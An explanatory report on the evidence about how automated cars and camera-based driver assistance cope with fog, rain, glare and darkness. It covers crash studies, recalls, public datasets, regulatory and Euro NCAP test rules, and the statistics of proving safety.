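Musk argues that radar made Tesla's cars less safe. In messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, he wrote that the cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". According to 试驾备忘录, he has also argued that conflicting sensor readings create ambiguity, which can be more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor.

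Simple statistics show when this could be true. Suppose a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂. The best weighted average gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/σ², and its typical error is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If the camera's error is 3 m and the radar's is 4 m, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36 and the combined error is 2.4 m, smaller than either sensor's alone. If the radar then picks up confusing reflections, perhaps from a metal bridge, its error might rise to 12 m. With the same weights, the combined error would rise to 4.7 m and the car would do better with the camera alone, which is the situation Musk describes.

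Fog or glare can make the combined estimate worse than the radar's alone. If the camera's error rises to 12 m and the radar's stays at 4 m, the old weights give an error of 7.8 m, nearly twice the radar's own. Correct new weights reduce it to 3.8 m. A second sensor therefore helps most when the system can identify which sensor has become unreliable. For a camera, that means detecting a degraded view, and NHTSA found FSD's ability to do this lacking.

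Musk conceded to Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Lambert replied that one did, and Electrek points out that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they do not depend on headlights or daylight. But as described earlier, fog can greatly shorten lidar's range, and ice can block radar.

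In April 2025 Tesla also announced a camera feature called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's summary of the first phase of the investigation. If the feature only changes how the sensor's readings are processed, it could preserve small differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards, but it could not recover detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the feature.

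In October 2026, Musk acknowledged that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect in poor light, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. This is the low-contrast problem described earlier. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* notes that his remark followed several cases in which Waymo's driverless taxis had injured or killed pets. Waymo's cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Yeniçağ, so additional sensors do not prevent every such collision.

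Tesla may have better evidence about radar than anyone outside the company. It gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek guesses from the title that the document shows radar detecting things cameras miss. NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after it removed radar. Comparing similar cars with and without radar would be far more informative than the nine crashes, which all involved a camera-only system.

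### A driverless taxi in floodwater

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the company has to decide in advance when and where they can safely run. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

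Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report gives no cause. Since the car had detected the water, it seems to have either misjudged the danger or chosen the wrong response. PlanT 2.0, the planner tested in simulation, failed in a similar way when it was given the position of every object but still drove badly in unfamiliar situations. A better image backbone might help the car judge the water's depth, but it would not correct a rule that let the car continue.

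On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain. The filing gives no threshold for rainfall or water depth. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that engineers were still working on a permanent software fix. Central control let Waymo restrict every car within hours, but because the cars share software, the company considered all 3,791 vehicles defective.

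Such restrictions also affect crash statistics, because a fleet that stays off the road in the worst weather will have few crashes in those conditions, regardless of how well its cars would have coped.

Between 2009 and 2015, self-driving cars from Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles in Mountain View, California, compared with 6.06 for human drivers, according to earlier research cited in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Another study cited in the paper found a higher crash rate for automated cars than for human drivers, although the automated cars drove in easier conditions and avoided snow. Both results are overall rates, so they do not show how automated cars perform in rain or darkness.

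### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Abdel-Aty and Ding's study compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Of the automated vehicles, 1,099 had Level 4 systems and 1,001 had Level 2 driver assistance. The study became known for finding that Level 4 vehicles were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk.

The figure is an odds ratio. If 20 of a fleet's crashes happen at dusk and 80 at other times, the odds of a crash being at dusk are 20/80 = 0.25. If human drivers have 5 crashes at dusk and 95 at other times, their odds are 5/95, or about 0.053, and the odds ratio is 0.25 / (5/95) = 4.75. Abdel-Aty and Ding used a matched analysis, which compares each crash of an automated vehicle with crashes of human-driven vehicles that are similar in respects the researchers choose. Matching can remove misleading differences between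 the groups, but the results depend on how the researchers do it.

In this study, the matched results point in the opposite direction from the simple percentages.

| Condition | Share of automated crashes, Levels 2 and 4 | Share of human-driven crashes | Matched odds ratio, Level 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.25 |
| Rain | 11% | 5% | 0.335 |

The discrepancy arises partly because the first column includes driver-assistance systems. Abdel-Aty and Ding report a difference of 13.65% in rain between these and Level 4 systems. If this means percentage points, about 4.5% of the Level 4 crashes happened in rain, almost the same share as for human drivers.

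The mixture of systems cannot explain the result for dawn and dusk. The 3.5% corresponds to about 74 crashes, and even if all of them had involved Level 4 vehicles, the unmatched odds ratio would be only 1.4. Most of the odds ratio of 5.25 must come from the matching and the other adjustments in the model. It may still be correct, but it is weak evidence that changing light makes automated cars perform worse.

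Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, and that shadows and reflections may interfere with them. They did not examine sensor data from the crashes to test this explanation. They also attribute the low odds in rain to radar and other sensors, but the odds may instead be low because operators kept their cars off the road in heavy rain.

Many of the crashes provide no evidence about automated perception. In 252 of the 319 rear-end crashes between Level 4 and human-driven vehicles, the human-driven vehicle hit the other from behind. The Level 4 vehicle hit the human-driven one in the remaining 67, but a person was driving it in 72% of those. That leaves about 19 crashes in which a vehicle driving itself ran into the one ahead.

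Hope's *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* notes that the study was also widely criticized for including few crashes involving automated vehicles and for relying on companies' own reports. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the quality of the data but pointed out that the study does not describe in detail which systems the cars used or what went wrong in each crash.

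Later work has nevertheless repeated the result as though it were a crash rate. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, for example, states that automated vehicles crash more often than human-driven ones at dawn and dusk. It also cites Tu and colleagues' separate analysis of test crashes, in which automated vehicles adapted poorly to low light. That analysis provides some independent support for a problem with light, but not for the figure of 5.25.

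### Crashes without miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. The supplement to Abdel-Aty and Ding's study calls this frequency "crucial", but an odds ratio calculated from crashes alone does not contain it. For a simple odds ratio, the relationship is

odds ratio = (M_A / M_H) × (R_A / R_H).

M is the distance driven at dawn and dusk divided by the distance driven at other times, and R is the crash rate at dawn and dusk divided by the rate at other times. A stands for automated vehicles and H for human-driven ones.

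Suppose automated cars drive 20% of their miles at dawn and dusk, and people drive 5% of theirs. The ratio of dawn-and-dusk miles to other miles is then 0.25 for automated cars (M_A) and 0.053 for people (M_H), so the difference in schedules alone would give an odds ratio of 4.75. If the observed ratio were 5.25, difficulty with the light could explain the remaining factor of about 1.1.

A high odds ratio can also result from good driving in daylight. Suppose automated cars and human drivers cover the same share of their miles at dusk and have the same crash rate then, but automated cars crash a fifth as often per mile at other times. The odds ratio is then 5, even though the automated cars never have a higher crash rate than human drivers.

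The Tesla investigation also lacks a figure for miles driven in poor visibility. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be a rate of 0.9 per million miles, but in 100 million miles the rate would be 0.09. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare. Nine is also a small count. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average count would be about 4 to 17.

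Drivers correct many failures of assistance systems, and those failures do not appear in crash records. If a system fails 1,000 times in fog and drivers correct 99% of the failures, the other 10 end in crashes. If a better network halves the failures to 500, but drivers trust it more and correct only 98%, there are still 10 crashes, and the improvement in perception would not appear in the crash record. Removing a warning chime could also change the number of crashes without changing what the cameras detect.

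Investigators may not know whether the system was driving at the time of a crash. On 13 October 2026, shortly before midnight, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that they had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active on impact, or that flares, flashing lights or darkness had affected the cameras.

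These records cannot show whether attention-based models cope better with bad conditions. The NHTSA documents and Waymo's recall report do not identify the cars' backbones, and Abdel-Aty and Ding combined crashes from many systems. A maker could test this by randomly assigning one of two backbones to each car, keeping everything else the same, and recording miles, interventions and crashes in each driving condition. Comparing crashes before and after an ordinary software update would not be enough, because the update might also change the training data, the warnings or the car's speed in fog.

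## What public tests leave out

Crashes happen in all kinds of light and weather, but researchers, regulators and carmakers mostly choose to test in clear air and on dry roads. As a result, there is little public evidence for some of the most difficult conditions, such as fog at night or a low sun over a wet road.

### Bad weather in the research datasets

In 2021 Sakaridis and colleagues counted the street images that had labelled regions and showed darkness or bad weather. The table gives the number of images in each dataset.

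| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nighttime Driving | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Outside ACDC, these datasets had only 174 foggy images in total. Of the 10,000 images in BDD100K's segmentation set, 0.2% showed fog, 2% rain, 3% night and 8% snow. A score based on 23 foggy images would be about as uncertain as the detection rate for ACDC's 22 night-time trucks.

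Public datasets cover bad conditions better for object detection than for segmentation, because drawing boxes takes less work than labelling every pixel. BDD100K's detection set has many night scenes, and the large nuScenes and Waymo Open datasets also include bad conditions. The datasets researchers most often use to train segmentation models, such as Cityscapes, contain almost none.

The images also come from few places. Nearly all the snow in the table is from ACDC, filmed in Switzerland, or BDD100K, filmed mostly in the United States. The violent rain in ERF fell in Singapore. A model that copes with Swiss snow may do worse where the lane markings, vehicles and snow clearing are different, since ConvNeXt-B scored 16 points lower on Indian streets than on German ones even without bad weather.

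Combinations of conditions are rarer still. Pairing day or night with clear weather, fog, rain or snow gives eight combinations, and ACDC covers only five because it has no bad weather at night. Raincouver is the only dataset in the table for which we can count images that combine conditions, since all 326 of its images show rain and 95 were taken at night. But it labels only 3 classes, compared with 19 in ACDC.

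Few datasets show how a model's performance changes as the weather gets worse. ACDC contains only intense examples of each condition, and it combines falling snow and snow on the ground in one category. The intense examples make the test demanding, but researchers cannot use them to find the visibility at which a detector starts to miss pedestrians. That threshold is more useful than an average score for setting a safe speed limit in fog.

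ACDC used a GoPro camera mounted outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Comparisons between conditions therefore include the effect of the glass and any water or reflections on it. This matters less when comparing two models on the same images.

Filling the gaps would take a lot of work. Labelling ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total, which is roughly seven years of full-time work for one person. A test set that covered fog, rain and snow at three strengths each, plus clear weather, all by day and by night, would have 20 combinations. Labelling a thousand images of each would take 66,000 hours at the same rate, and researchers would first have to capture images of heavy snow, dense fog and violent rain at night.

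### The US emergency-braking rule

Official tests could cover the conditions that datasets lack, but most exclude bad weather. The US federal standard *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks made from September 2029. The system must brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h.

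However, the standard requires this only in tests on a dry road, with clean sensors and no rain, snow, fog or smoke. Testers may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel. A car could meet these braking requirements and still fail to brake for a pedestrian in the rain.

The test surface also has very good grip, with a friction coefficient of 1.02. The car must stop for a stationary vehicle, without the driver braking, at speeds up to 80 km/h. At that speed, the formula used earlier gives a braking distance of about 25 m on the test surface and 63 m on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. A system that braked at the last safe moment for the test track would brake 38 m too late on that wet road.

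Darkness is the main exception. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), explains that the standard requires cars to detect pedestrians by night as well as by day. In the dark tests, ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, a hundredth of the brightest street lighting in the IIHS clothing tests. Testers use low beams and high beams in separate runs. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

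The standard also requires the system to check continuously for loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver if it can no longer meet the braking requirements. This should help with mud or ice on a sensor. It is less clear whether the requirement covers fog, which obscures the road without blocking the sensor. The standard specifies no test procedure for this requirement, although it does for the braking requirements.

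Even these requirements may be delayed. A carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. In March 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. In early August, the published text still had the 2029 date.

### Euro NCAP's points for bad weather

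Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, began awarding points in 2026 for systems that keep working in bad weather. But its track tests take place in good weather. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a road with no visible moisture, no falling rain or snow, and visibility of more than 1 km. Testers do not drive towards or away from direct sunlight.

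The standard night tests use pedestrian dummies, some crossing the road under street lighting and others walking along an unlit road. Night tests with cars, motorcycles and bicycles are not routine, though Euro NCAP may request them.

Euro NCAP awards points for bad weather under a category called robustness, which covers changes to the standard test. Some of these changes affect how the other road user moves, and laboratories check a random selection of them on the track. Others affect what the car's sensors receive, and for rain, fog, dirt and low sun, Euro NCAP relies on evidence from the carmaker.

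The table compares these arrangements with the US rule.

| Condition | US braking rule | Euro NCAP track tests | Euro NCAP points for makers' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Pedestrians only | Pedestrians; others on request | Yes, for tests normally done by day |
| Rain | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| Fog | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| Low sun | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| Snow | Excluded | Excluded | Not named, though the category includes ice |
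| Wet road | Excluded | Excluded | Not named, though the category includes moisture |

Coping with bad weather earns few points. Frontal collisions are worth 60 points, 6 of them for robustness. In each type of test, the robustness points are divided equally among all the changes that apply. If ten apply, a claim to work in bad weather earns 0.6 points out of 60. Rain, fog and dirt count as a single change, so a maker gains nothing extra for handling each of them.

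Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), makers should submit at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each type of road user, showing that the system recognises it in bad weather. They need not submit separate clips for rain and fog. Because makers choose the clips, the clips can show that detection is possible but not how often it fails. If a system recognised only 20 of 100 pedestrians in fog, the maker would still have 20 successful clips to choose from.

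The template also has fields for detection rates, false alarms and distance driven, which would be much more informative, but makers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. It records what share of the driving was done at night and on dry, wet or snowy roads, but the only options for the sky are clear and cloudy. Even a completed template would therefore not show how many kilometres the cars had driven in fog or falling rain.

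Euro NCAP says it aims to judge whether the maker made reasonable efforts to test the system, and it does not compare makers' figures. It accepts some loss of performance in bad conditions, provided the system does not stop working entirely and the maker can justify the loss. A car can therefore earn the points even if it detects pedestrians later in fog than in clear air.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) covers headlight glare with two night tests, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a stationary car that faces the test car with its headlights on. It contains no procedure for rain, fog, snow or low sun.

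Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that consumer tests must be repeatable, affordable and comparable between laboratories. Natural fog meets none of these requirements, but artificial rain is more practical, as the sprinklers on the Ohio track and AAA's windscreen nozzle showed, although neither reproduces every effect of a storm. An early working draft listed bad weather and low sun as variations for most frontal tests. Euro NCAP now aims to add weather and light variations to its assessments in 2029 or later.

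The same research shows why good results on a plain, dry track may not carry over to other conditions. Palao and colleagues report trials with four cars in which small changes, such as traffic cones beside the road or a partly hidden pedestrian, made some cars brake much worse. Changes in how the other road user moved caused problems more often than changes in what the sensors received. The trials did not include fog or rain, but they showed that a high score on a standard test can depend on the details of that test.

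Australia and New Zealand have their own programme, with ANCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) as its protocol for 2026 to 2028.

### UN rules and ISO 21448

Emergency braking only assists a driver. For vehicles that drive themselves, the draft of the United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 started from the weather and lighting that the maker includes in the operational design domain. A maker that excludes snow has little reason to show that its cars can drive in it. Approval is therefore evidence of performance in a particular type of weather only if the maker's declared limits include it.

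Weather limits for self-driving cars are hard to set well. In workshops for the 2018–2019 track tests, experts told the U.S. Department of Transportation that the weather-related limits of automated vehicles were poorly understood. There were also no clear guidelines on when an automated trip should begin or continue. A company might know that its cars cannot drive in dense fog and still struggle to decide when to call them back, based on a forecast and a few camera views.

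ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example would be a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun even though the camera is undamaged. Checks for broken parts would not detect this failure.

Under the standard, makers should identify conditions that could trigger such failures and estimate the risk. They should then improve the system or restrict its use, test it in the known dangerous situations, and search for ones nobody has thought of. They should keep looking for new problems after the cars go on sale.

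Under ISO 21448, each maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The standard does not prescribe a fog test or a minimum detection rate, and it does not require makers to publish their test results. Two companies can both follow it while testing in very different weather, and the public may have no way to tell which tested more thoroughly.

### What crash and testing reports record

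Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use at the time or shortly before. The reports include the weather, lighting and road surface condition, so they can show how many reported crashes happened on wet roads or in the dark. NHTSA publishes much of the data.

The weather and lighting categories in crash reports are too broad to show how difficult the conditions were. A report can list the weather as fog without showing whether visibility was 50 m or 500 m. A crash that happened while the car was driving toward a low sun may be recorded as clear weather in daylight. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the crash description and software version confidential, although these may be the only clues to whether the cameras were at fault.

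Since a June 2025 amendment to the reporting rules, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if its only notable consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reported crashes in rain after that date could therefore come from the new rules rather than from better cameras. NHTSA also suspects Tesla of under-reporting crashes, which would distort the numbers further.

California collected more information about test vehicles. For years, it required companies to report collisions on a form with boxes for weather, lighting and road surface. Companies also submitted annual reports of their mileage and of each disengagement, in which a fault or safety concern ended automated driving. Readers could calculate disengagements per mile from these annual reports, but the reports did not break down mileage by weather or light.

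The disengagement reports therefore have the same weakness as the crash records discussed earlier. Suppose a company reports 10 disengagements in rain and 90 in dry weather. If it drove 5% of its miles in rain, disengagements were about twice as frequent per mile in rain as in dry weather. If it drove 20% of its miles in rain, they were less than half as frequent. Adding a column for miles driven in rain to the mileage report would let readers calculate the two rates.

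### The miles needed to show that a system is safe

Even complete records might contain too few miles in fog to show that a system is safe there. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a record of no deaths:

r = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N.

This is the same calculation as for the track tests, adapted to a large number of miles. NHTSA estimates that about 1.2 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2024. Treating each death as a separate event, a system would need

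N = 3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. If 1% of its driving took place in fog, collecting 250 million miles in fog would take 25 billion miles in total.

The comparison assumes that people are as safe in fog as they are on average. If the human death rate in fog were three times the average, the system would need only 83 million miles in fog, or 8.3 billion miles in total. A fair test would use the human rate in similar fog, on similar roads and at similar times of day, but that rate is much harder to measure than the national average.

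A safe system could easily fail this test. If its true death rate matched the human average, it would average about three deaths in 250 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. The chance of no deaths would be 22% at half the human rate and 74% at a tenth of it. Proving safety this way therefore usually takes more than the minimum number of miles.

Only a very large fleet could drive 25 billion miles in a practical amount of time. If each of the 3,791 Waymo cars in the flooding recall drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need about 130 years. If 3.2 million Teslas each drove 5,000 miles a year with FSD engaged, they would need about 19 months. But a driver supervises FSD, so a low death rate would show that the driver and the system were safe together, not that the system would be safe alone.

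Software updates make the problem harder. A maker that replaces its network every few months cannot simply add up the miles driven by all versions, because an update might improve detection by day but worsen it in fog. Comparing a convolutional backbone with an attention-based one by miles driven would require enough miles with each.

Studying events more frequent than deaths reduces the distance a test must cover. If a type of near miss occurs 1,000 times as often as a death, the same calculation requires 25 million miles instead of 25 billion. This helps only if near misses reliably predict fatal crashes. A system that never detects a pedestrian in fog may not brake or swerve, so the car may record no near miss even when the pedestrian barely escapes.

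### Research models and the networks in real cars

None of the benchmark scores in the earlier sections comes from a network known to run in a car on sale, and tests of commercial cars do not identify which network the car runs. Palao and colleagues argue that knowing whether a failure began in perception or elsewhere has limited value for consumer testing, but a comparison of backbones depends on that information.

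Results from research models could understate how well commercial systems perform, because a maker can train on far more images from its own cameras, combine several frames and use radar or lidar as well. They could also overstate it, because a car's computer must process every frame quickly and may not be able to run the largest ViTs. The ranking of architectures could change if a maker had to shrink a transformer more than a CNN to reach the required speed.

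Companies could take part in some benchmarks without revealing their designs. For ACDC, a company would submit only its network's outputs, which the organisers would score against their private labels. The company might reasonably object that the images come from an unfamiliar camera and that its system normally uses video from several directions. But a low score on single images would at least show which conditions deserved a closer look.

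Makers reply that their private tests cover much more than public ones. Euro NCAP's template lists the main methods: targeted driving to collect training data, long-term trials with instrumented cars, large campaigns with test drivers, data from customers' cars, and track tests. Customers' cars are especially valuable for rare weather, because a fleet of a million cars will drive through more fog in a day than a research team could film in years. Their images also come from the cameras the network uses.

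This is a good argument that makers could know how their systems perform in bad weather, but not evidence that the systems perform well. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, good results on public recordings did not carry over to a moving car, and good results on private recordings may not either. Fleet data can also miss failures, because a car cannot send back every frame and the maker has to choose which moments to save, such as when the driver brakes suddenly. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver, nothing may trigger the car to save that moment.

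Outsiders can check only some of the makers' claims about their systems. Anyone can buy a car and test it in the rain or at night, as AAA and IIHS have done. Researchers can count the published crash reports, and Euro NCAP can ask a maker for more evidence. Regulators can request internal data, as NHTSA did when it asked Tesla for FSD's detection distances in fog and glare. The public cannot see a maker's detection rates, the number of miles they are based on or the cases the maker excluded unless the maker or the regulator releases them.
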